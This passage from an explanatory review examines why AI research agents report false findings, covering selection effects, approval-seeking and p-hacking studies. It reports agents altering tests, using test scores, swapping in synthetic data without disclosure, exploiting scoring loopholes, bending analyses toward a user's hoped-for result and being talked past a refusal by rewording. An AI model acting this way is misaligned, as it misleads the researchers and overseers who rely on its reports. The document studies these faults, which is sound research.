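| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared with trivial preferences, such as which of two equivalent ways of building a list the grader liked. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to the documents.

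Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. On one of the style preferences, its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model with the same kind of training showed a much smaller rise, from 2 points to 15.

These experiments show that a model can become more responsive to its grader during training, which is a premise of the approval argument. The grader was automated, however, so the experiments do not show that human approval has this effect. The o3 evidence comes from a single run without safety training, and the tasks were mostly short coding problems rather than research projects lasting days. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that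 has learned to please its grader will therefore report good news only if it expects the grader to reward that.

### What the explanation predicts

No known experiment has retrained a research agent to show that any of these causes produces its false claims. A direct test would train copies of one model with different rewards for honest null results, then give every copy the same failed experiment to write up. For now, most of the case rests on inference from behaviour, which has other possible causes. For example, keeping the best of many runs makes results look good whatever the model has learned. Some errors even favour negative results, as when Agon dropped ideas after one bad run.

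If models have learned to seek approval, their errors should favor the result the user or grader wants. An agent whose user hopes that a method will fail should be too quick to report failure, which researchers can test by having users ask for a particular result. The errors should also grow or shrink between saved versions of a model as the rewards change. If the cause is publication bias, base models should already be too optimistic, whatever the user hopes for, especially in fields where most failures go unpublished. If the cause is the missing signal, agents should report accurately where an easy and reliable check exists. Where none does, they should sometimes claim success too early and sometimes give up too soon.

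## The case that choosing the best run creates false findings

A pipeline that runs many variants of an experiment and keeps the best can produce false findings even if the model has not learned to please people by reporting good news, because the highest score tends to come from a lucky run. On this view, the false claims come from the rule for choosing results.

### The best of fifty equal runs

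Suppose an agent writes 50 versions of an image classifier, each of which would label 80% of all images correctly. It scores every version on a test set of 1,000 images. The standard error of each score, meaning the typical size of its random variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will on average lie 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy. The agent should therefore expect its best version to score about 82.8%, which makes it look 2.8 points better than it is.

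The same calculation works for other numbers. If K versions all have a true accuracy of p and the test has n items, the expected inflation is about

c(K) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where c(K) is the average highest value among K random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For versions that are 80% accurate, this gives:

| Versions tried | c(K) | Inflation on 1,000 items | Inflation on 10,000 items |
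| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

A researcher who tries five versions by hand can expect the best score to be inflated by 1.5 points on the smaller test. An agent that can run experiments with little effort might try 500, and can expect 3.8 points. The inflation grows slowly with the number of runs, since a hundred times as many runs multiply it by only 2.6. Test size matters more, because cutting the number of test items to a hundredth multiplies the inflation by ten.

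The real inflation is usually smaller than these figures because the agent scores every version on the same items. If the test set contains many easy images, all 50 scores rise together, and this shared rise adds nothing to the gain from choosing the highest. The scores differ only because of images that some versions get right and others get wrong. If errors were independent, two versions that are each 80% accurate would have one right and the other wrong on 32% of the images. But variants of one program tend to make the same mistakes. If that share is only 10% for every pair, the expected inflation falls from 2.8 points to 1.6.

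Testing every version on the same items shrinks the winner's margin but doesn't make a false win less likely. Suppose the established method is another classifier with 80% accuracy, as similar to the 50 versions as they are to each other, and its developers scored it once. Each of the 51 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so, ties aside, the agent will find a version that appears to beat the established method 50 times out of 51. Statistical corrections for multiple tests work only if someone has counted the attempts.

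Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe in *Winning by Peeking* how this happened with their own program, Orcetra, which uses guided random search, without a language model, to find a good model of a dataset. Orcetra appeared to win on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established competitors. But it had scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best, whereas the competitors chose their models on training data and used the test set once. The p-value for Orcetra's record against one competitor was below 10⁻⁴⁵. This did not protect against a false finding, because the test checked only whether Orcetra won more often than chance would allow, and the selection rule helped it win.

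Zhang and Zhao then repeated the search on a sample of the datasets. Within each run, they compared the best test score with the test score of the candidate that did best on separate validation data. The difference averaged 0.11 points after two candidates and 0.27 after 80. An earlier calculation that treated the errors as independent had suggested an upper limit of 1.30 points. Much of the gap between that limit and the measured difference arises because the candidates were scored on the same test items, and part of it arises because a candidate chosen on validation data is already better than average.

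Even 0.27 points is large compared with Orcetra's original median lead of 0.10 over its better competitor on the classification datasets. Changing only the selection rule lowered Orcetra's share of wins from 37.5% to 32.7% on 104 datasets. But Zhang and Zhao attribute most of its lost advantage, not to selection, but to the equal computing resources they enforced in the second comparison. Orcetra had originally overrun its 60-second time limit, taking a median of 120 seconds.

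### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many research agents choose what to keep after every run instead of once at the end. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent changes some code, trains a model briefly, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Because each attempt is short, the agent can make this choice many times.

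If selection causes the inflation, it should shrink as the evaluation set grows, even when nobody has a preference about the result. Hu and Tang (2026) tested this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for a task. Each model wrote four new versions at a time, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. The choice depended only on the scores, so a model's tendency to please could not influence it.

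Hu and Tang tested the final instructions on 600 items that the loop had never used. When the loop scored its rewrites on 16 items, its own final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-item loops recorded an average gain of 12.5 points, but accuracy on unseen items changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loops did make real progress on a task of classifying general questions, where the smaller model gained 13.7 points on unseen items when it used 16 items for selection and 24.2 when it used 256.

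Most candidates in these loops were worse than the version already in place. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of further rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. A change that lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the measured difference will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop will record an average gain of half a standard error for a change that did harm.

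An agent that sees its scores can also use them to design attempts that score better, rather than relying on luck alone. An appendix to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, describes a coding agent that tried to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and saw how well each method predicted one of the six from the other five. Over 34 methods, this validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had used each score to design its next attempt, so its methods came to fit the peculiarities of those six models. A single unseen model gives only a rough measure of the true error, but an improvement as large as the one the agent observed should have shown up on it.

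### Four experiments on an invented task

These examples show what selection can do, but not whether AI scientist systems select on the wrong data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* on two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. Like The AI Scientist, Agent Laboratory can take a project from a research question to a finished paper.

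Luo and colleagues invented a task because the underlying models might have memorised a familiar benchmark's data or learned which datasets were popular, which would have made the results hard to interpret. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule can combine several conditions, for instance that the row contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol is red. Inventing the task also let the experimenters control the difficulty of the data and the errors in it.

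In the experiment on benchmark choice, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets on which to test its method. The datasets ranged from easy to extremely hard, but they had random letters for names and their order changed from run to run. Each came with a record score, supposedly the best earlier result, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Without the record scores, it still did so in 79.6% of cases. A random choice of four would produce that set about once in 4,845 tries. Taking the first four is careless, but it does not favour easy datasets because the order changed between runs.

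The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it saw the record scores. It made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the scores were missing and the 20% that an even spread would give. These figures come from the roughly one in three research plans that named any datasets. The system chose before running an experiment, so it was not picking among its own results. It may even have made its task harder, since a high record leaves little room for improvement. Still, a paper that tests a method mainly on easy data makes the method look more accurate than it is.

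To test whether the systems had used test data during training, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the flipped labels had been used in training. They found no sign of this in 20 runs of each system.

Some runs instead exceeded the ceiling because the agent had changed the data. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97.5% once and 100% three times, in runs where it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory scored 71% against a ceiling of 70% in a run that used only a subset of the data, which may well have contained a slightly smaller share of flipped labels. In another run it generated synthetic data. Agent Laboratory disclosed neither change in its papers, and The AI Scientist v2 did not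 always disclose its changes.

Public accounts have made stronger claims. In a December 2025 talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems peek at test data. The magazine Undark (2026) reported that both systems seemed to make up datasets while their papers named the original as the source. The latest version of the paper supports the narrower claim that neither system peeked but some of the systems' papers failed to mention a change of data. Using synthetic data without disclosing it is a serious fault, but it doesn't come from choosing the best run, so it isn't evidence that choosing the best run creates false findings. Undisclosed subsampling is more relevant because results on a smaller test set are noisier, which makes it more likely that the best run scored highest by chance.

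In the experiment on metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They mislabelled particular test examples to make one measure lower than the other, so a system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one. When the task description listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was higher, but three runs are too few to show a pattern.

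The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it used neither and substituted another, such as the F1 score or the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse in either system, but the arbitrary choices still create forking paths, since a reader can't tell why a paper uses one measure and not another.

### Swapping the test scores

The remaining experiment directly tested the step in which each system compares finished experiments and selects which to develop or report. This step can see the experiments' test scores. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects from each system and picked five candidate experiments from each project. The five candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They ran the selection step ten times on each project's five candidates.

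They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate received the worst score and vice versa, but left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should, would make the same choices as before.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
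| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, so both were using the test scores. The change was much larger in The AI Scientist v2, which never chose the weakest candidate before the swap and chose it about half the time afterwards. If it had used only test scores, it would have chosen that candidate about 80% of the time. Agent Laboratory still chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores more often than any other.

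The 200 choices in each column come from only 20 projects, so they are not independent, but shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A candidate that does badly in training and validation but excels on the test set should also raise suspicion of a bug or a leak, as the perfect scores that Goodfire's agents accepted without question should have.

The swap shows which scores the systems use, but it does not measure how much their papers overstate their results. In ordinary use, the candidate that does best on validation data will often do best on the test set too, so either score would lead to the same choice. The test set in this experiment had 10,000 examples, and choosing the best of five equally good candidates with 80% accuracy on a test that size would inflate the score by at most half a percentage point. The inflation would be larger for a system that chooses repeatedly among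 dozens of experiments, or that has shrunk its test set without disclosing it.

Training may also contribute to the result. In The AI Scientist v2, a language model chooses the run, and a model that had learned to prefer positive results might favor a high test score. The swap can't distinguish that preference from a neutral habit of picking the highest visible number. The evidence that selection alone is enough comes from Orcetra and from the loops that Hu and Tang studied, where a fixed rule made the choice.

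### Why heavy reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused the same machine-learning benchmarks for years, mostly without the false improvements that such reuse should produce. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but methods that had improved accuracy on the old sets generally improved it on the new ones too. A study of more than a hundred public competitions also found little sign that entrants had overfitted to the scores they could see.

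Bertran and colleagues found the same with agents. They let Claude models work on eight machine-learning tasks for up to several hundred rounds each, guided only by a validation score. On all eight tasks, performance on unseen data stayed close to the validation score throughout. The agents did equally well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best.

Bertran and colleagues' proposed explanation is that successful methods are simple. A good method usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule, and a description that short can't encode the quirks of a particular validation set. To test this, they compressed the agents' strategies into prompts of 32 tokens (words or fragments of words) and gave them to fresh agents that had no access to the validation data. Of 41 new best scores set by the original agents, the fresh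 agents matched 38 to within 5%.

The result was different when the agents had direct access to the validation examples and were told to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". In some of these tasks, the validation set was also smaller or contained wrong labels. At 38 of 102 such points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from a short description could not reproduce any of these 38 results.

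This evidence fits the best-of-many calculation better than it may seem to, because Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, or millions of tokens for the language task. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points with 5,000 examples and 10 points with the 16 examples in Hu and Tang's smallest condition. Choosing the best run can therefore account for all of a small improvement on a small test set, though it barely affects a claim of a large improvement on a large one. Research agents often use small tests, such as Agon's five-episode robot trial.

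### Would a better model remove the problem?

One objection to Luo and colleagues' findings is that they tested 2025 systems with models that are now old. They had to replace the default coding model in The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini because the original was no longer available. A newer model might well read a list of datasets more carefully, or disclose that it had used a subset, so the rates in these experiments may be a poor guide to current systems. They also tested only two systems, which is too few to represent the rest.

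The objection is weaker against the selection effect itself, because the formula for the inflation includes the number of versions, their accuracy and the size of the test set, but not the model's behavior. A more capable model can even strengthen the effect by running more experiments in the same time.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, shows how much the selection step matters when the model stays the same. The researchers ran agents using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 past data-science competitions and ranked the results against the human entrants. In one version, the agents split the data as they liked and reported their own scores. In the other, the system split the data once, hid the answers from the agents, scored every program itself, and kept separate data for the final choice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the stricter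 procedure raised the average rank by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and by 18.4 after 72. Without it, the results did not improve between 24 and 72 hours.

They attribute the damage to lucky splits and faulty evaluation code, because choosing the final program on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen data. This is probably because the programs shared the same test items, which cancels out most of the luck that comes from giving each program its own split and then picking the highest score. Scoring every candidate in the same way may therefore matter more than reserving fresh data for the last step, at least in searches of this length. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen programs, not the honesty of a written report, but a system that picks a program for its lucky score will also report that score.

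Hu and Tang found that the inflation persisted with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. They started some loops from instructions that were already good, which left little to improve, and only 5% of the rewrites for the question-classification task were real improvements. In the four planned runs per task, loops with 16 items reported gains of 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on the banking task. Accuracy on unseen items fell by 2.2 points on question classification and did not change on the banking task. This model is still small, but stronger ones could have the same problem, since the better a method already is, the more likely an apparent improvement is to be luck.

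Where the model itself chooses the best run, as in The AI Scientist v2, a better model could still reduce false findings by changing the selection step. It might ignore the test scores, or write code that hides them until the end.

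## The case that AI agents can be more disciplined than human researchers

Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, and significant results are easier to publish, so a person who p-hacks often gains by it. An AI research agent has no career to advance. It can also record every step it takes, run hundreds of versions of an analysis and report them all. Optimists think the false claims of current agents are a temporary problem, and Goodfire expects many of the faults on its list to go away as models improve. For the optimists to be right, agents only have to do better than people.

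### How often human researchers do it

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, asked more than 2,000 American psychologists whether they had ever engaged in ten such practices. Some respondents knew that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were, as estimated by an algorithm. In that group, the admission rates included:

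| Practice | Share who admitted it |
| --- | --- |
| Leaving some of a study's outcome measures out of the paper | 66.5% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 58.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 43.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction | 35.0% |
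| Falsifying data | 1.7% |

Fiedler and Schwarz (2016), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that doing something once is different from doing it regularly. They surveyed German psychologists, accounted for how often each practice occurred, and got much lower estimates. For example, a psychologist who leaves out an outcome measure in one study in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of doing so at least once in ten studies, which is close to the rate in the first row. The share of researchers who admit to a practice at any point in their careers is therefore not comparable with the share of an agent's runs that contain a fault.

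Economists have looked for traces of p-hacking in published results instead of asking researchers about it. They usually test an effect with a t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. In a large sample, the p-value falls below 0.05 when the t-statistic exceeds about 1.96 in absolute value. Without p-hacking or selective publication, values just above 1.96 should be about as common as values just below it. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) collected more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals and found too many just above 1.96. The problem was worst in studies that used instrumental variables, which rely on an outside influence on the supposed cause. It was less severe in difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group.

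Much of this surplus, called bunching, must come from how authors analyse their data or which projects they choose to submit, rather than from journals rejecting papers that fall just short. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, examined manuscripts submitted to a journal and found significant bunching before any editor had made a decision. Reviewers favoured significant results, but editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without review, and the whole process had little effect on the distribution.

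Rounding can also create bunching where there is no p-hacking, when t-statistics are calculated from the rounded estimates and standard errors that papers report. An estimate of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 gives a t-statistic of exactly 2, just past the 5% threshold, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere between 1.4 and 3. When Kranz and Pütz (2022) adjusted for rounding in their comment on *Methods Matter*, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies but remained for instrumental variables.

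An absence of bunching also doesn't show that researchers are behaving well. Removing awkward observations one at a time lowers the p-value gradually, so a researcher can stop just below 0.05, whereas switching to another outcome measure makes it jump, perhaps to 0.01. The statistics blog Data Colada calls the gradual kind slow p-hacking and argues that only this kind causes bunching. It compared two equally untrustworthy simulated literatures, in which p-hacking had raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%. The one with slow p-hacking would have looked much worse under the methods used by Brodeur, Cook and Heyes.

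### Running every analysis and showing them all

Agents can repeat analyses more easily than people can. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many defensible versions of an analysis and report all the results, so readers can see how much the findings depend on the researchers' choices. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, predicts that agents will do this on an unprecedented scale. It also suggests that a graduate student could complete in a summer a large replication project that used to take years.

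Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of the economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter, describes a small trial in which Cunningham gave 15 isolated agents the same Brazilian dataset and method, with three runs in each of five software packages. The agents agreed on every structural choice, such as which group to use for comparison, but adjusted for different background variables. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.442, although the average standard error they reported was only 0.185. A reader who saw just one analysis could not tell that estimates varied across agents and software by more than its reported uncertainty. Printing all 15 makes the disagreement visible, although Cunningham notes that nobody yet knows how to list every choice an analyst could make.

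Running many agents takes little effort, which also makes p-hacking easier. Goodfire recommends giving several agents the same open-ended question because "as long as one stumbles upon a useful insight, the aggregate effort was worthwhile". But a researcher who then reports only the successful agent has chosen the best of many runs. Goodfire also counts agreement among all the agents as replication. Such agreement helps rule out a one-off coding error, but agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

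People can also hold agents to stricter rules than most human assistants would tolerate. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of automated decision-making in a game and a conveyor simulator, agents helped design the experiments, write the code and draft the analyses. Before each experiment, the researchers froze the plan and recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later edit. They tested every analysis script on cases with known answers, and a program checked each number in the paper against the log files. These checks caught a statistic that wrongly included decisions taken without ammunition, and a draft in which an agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so. The discipline came from the procedure, and the second error shows why the agents needed it.

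### The search for p-hacking in 651 automated papers

The Social Catalyst Lab's APE project (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) offers a way to look for p-hacking when no human author stands to gain from a result. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) describes APE as an open platform and uses its papers to study whether agents do better when they follow well-established lines of research. According to a summary of *Project APE*, Claude Code proposes public policy questions, downloads real public data, writes the analysis and drafts the paper. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, and the agent revises its work in response.

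In March 2026 Cunningham collected all 651 papers on the platform. He sent them to an OpenAI model to extract their methods and how they presented their findings, as he describes in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. He also reconstructed t-statistics from the printed estimates and standard errors, found a spike at 2, and concluded that the agents were p-hacking.

Three days later he retracted that conclusion, after a reader's question led him to see that the spike came from rounding, the same problem Kranz and Pütz had found in the human data. His bunching ratio compared results just past the threshold with results just short of it, so a value near 1 means no excess. Personal Learnings reports that the ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02 when he dropped every t-statistic of exactly 2. His original conclusion was a premature discovery claim, made by an expert working with an AI agent.

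The corrected analysis shows no sign of bunching, but this is weak evidence of good conduct. Dropping every value of exactly 2 also discards some genuine results, all from the significant side of the threshold, so the correction may go too far. Rerunning the papers' code to get unrounded figures would avoid this. The choice of which p-values to analyze could also hide p-hacking. Simonsohn (2015), in *Falsely Reassuring*, warns against taking reassurance from all the p-values in a set of papers, because many come from tests that nobody had a reason to manipulate, and these can obscure the few that matter. Searching across different outcome measures also might not produce a spike.

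The comparison with people also favors agents less than it first appears. *AI One-Shot Papers*, summarizing Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), reports that 64.2% of the 592 APE papers then available were difference-in-differences or related event studies. Only about 35% of comparable working papers by economists mention the method. Most APE papers should therefore be compared with human difference-in-differences studies, where the excess at the 5% threshold also disappeared after the correction for rounding, so agents and economists look much the same on this measure.

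### A community of 936 agents

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues studied agents' habits more directly in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint released on 19 November 2026. Maier (2026) describes the study in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the research topics and supplied hardware and money, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and talked in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, but Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site *Hayadan*, notes that the subjects also included solar physics and checks of medical research.

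The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Few human research groups keep anything comparable. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Earlier systems often invented figures, and this is good evidence that these agents did not.

A ledger is less useful for showing that a number means what the paper says. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes fabricated numbers from misattributed ones, which come from a real experiment but are assigned to the wrong run, metric or experiment. A link to a real output file rules out fabrication, but somebody has to check that it is the right file to rule out misattribution. Even a correctly attributed number can come from an experiment that didn't test the hypothesis.

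In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing a result. Maier lists this among the habits that appeared without anyone imposing them. It compares well with human science, where a public correction can damage a researcher's reputation. But each correction means that an agent had announced something it should have checked first. Nobody knows how many mistakes the agents made, so the 32 corrections could cover most of them or only a few.

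Only 22.6% of all the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis, a share that would be much higher if p-hacking were widespread. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Human papers report success far more often (Chauhan assumed 92% for psychology), though this may also be because people choose safer hypotheses and leave failed studies unpublished.

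However, the agents often misread their negative results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a negative result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 2 points with a standard error of 2. The result is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6, so the data are compatible with a large improvement. An agent would be wrong to conclude from this result either that the method does nothing or that it is a breakthrough. The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests too quickly, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

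The preprint also compares 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models, which could not see the authors' names, scored the agents' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale for both rigour and how well the claims fitted the evidence. The human papers scored slightly higher for novelty and significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. As in the study with hashed plans, a strict procedure seems to have mattered more than the use of agents. The Gemini models read only the text, so a paper could also score well by sounding careful.

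Some of the restraint may reflect the kind of work the agents chose, since an author who isn't trying to beat a competing method has less reason to search for a winning run. Among papers on continual learning, which concerns how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones, 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest competing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most of the other agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves, without offering a solution.

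### Borrowed incentives and unread logs

An AI agent can produce false findings even though it has no career to advance. *The era of the statisticAIn?* reports that Claude, when given a dataset of pure noise to analyse, presented several spurious findings with attractive graphs and a plausible explanation for each. Many possible tests and a request for findings were enough to produce them, even though nobody's promotion depended on the result.

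Agents also work for people who have careers, and a user's hopes can take the place of the career motive that the agent lacks. Personal Learnings recounts that Cunningham gave minimum-wage data to 300 Claude agents and primed some of them to expect job losses. The primed agents moved towards methods and samples that made the estimated losses larger. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports an analysis of 39 million papers in which claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. Other things changed over the same years, so the timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause, but one would expect such claims to become more common if these tools were already making scientists more willing to report failure.

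Incentives may at least be easier to change for agents than for people. The system the 936 agents worked under eventually gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, a reform that human scientists have discussed for decades. This supports a weaker version of the optimistic view, that agents are as disciplined as the people who set their goals want them to be.

Human researchers also rarely leave as complete a record of their work as AI agents can. Cunningham found that Claude Code automatically saves a log of each session, including the agent's reasoning and the work it abandons. The logs from the minimum-wage experiment showed agents dropping analyses that contradicted the answer they had been primed to expect. A referee who received only the finished paper would not have seen those analyses or the reasoning behind dropping them.

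Reading the record of an agent's work can be easy and effective. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, lists four incidents in which agents exploited a loophole in their scoring. In two of them, the agents described the exploit in their own reports before the human operator noticed it in the scores. Some agents also reported errors in the operator's software instead of exploiting them. Agents can also help check the record. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, cites the political scientist Carlisle Rainey's argument that researchers should at least use coding agents to check for errors, such as a program that reads a variance as a standard deviation.

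The difficulty is the amount of material. Spending one second on each of the 1.92 million numbers in the agents' ledger would take a person more than 13 weeks at 40 hours a week, longer than the experiment itself. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of agents work on optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had more output than they could review. They estimate that a full review would take them months. Goodfire calls such a backlog "shallow validation debt" because unreviewed experiments don't stop people from getting on with related work, but that description holds only as long as nobody builds on the unreviewed results.

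The 936 agents tried to solve the problem themselves by founding a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrections disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. These figures show that the agents' self-correction had left many errors in place, but they don't give the share of papers that were wrong, since several criticisms may concern the same paper.

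The agent editor found other faults by reading the code of three waiting submissions. In one, the program that verified answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a fourth agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant. The ledger could not have exposed the leak, because a run had actually produced the 91.7% figure. The editor found the three faults within 15 minutes, but it turned to the code only because the referee panel had stopped work during a credit outage.

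## Whether agents bend an analysis when someone wants a result

The Claude agents that Cunningham primed to expect job losses behaved as the training view predicts. The optimistic view predicts that agents will report the same result whatever their user hopes for. In 2026, several research teams tested these predictions by giving agents identical data and changing only what the user seemed to want.

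### How researchers' opinions affect their estimates

The usual human benchmark is a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, in which 73 research teams used the same data, from a survey repeated in many countries, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026).

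Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the study and found that the teams' estimates tracked their views on immigration. Teams opposed to immigration tended to measure the stock of immigrants already in a country, include fewer countries and analyse one survey question at a time. Teams in favour tended to measure the flow of new arrivals and include more countries, or to combine the questions into one scale. All of these choices are defensible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts the average gap between the two camps' estimates at 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population.

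The teams' opinions had less influence on their conclusions than on their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the 24 teams most opposed to immigration with 24 neutral ones, and in each group only two teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The researchers already held their opinions before the study, so part of the gap in estimates could come from other differences between the camps, such as the methods common in their disciplines. With agents, an experimenter can assign the opinion and hold everything else constant.

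### A refusal that depends on the wording

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed data from one of four political science papers that had found no effect or almost none. The request was either neutral or stated a hypothesis, and it came with one of four levels of pressure to find a significant result. The 64 combinations of agent, paper, wording and pressure averaged ten sessions each.

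Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests and refused when a user asked outright for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct. But they complied when the user presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. They searched systematically through alternative specifications (combinations of variables, samples and statistical models), and their estimates grew.

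Multiverse analyses also report how far an estimate can move, which is probably why the request did not look like misconduct. The agents seem to have recognised p-hacking by how the user described it, not by what the search would do. Their refusal is still useful because a user who means no harm is unlikely to get around it by accident, but it offers little protection against a user who is trying to p-hack.

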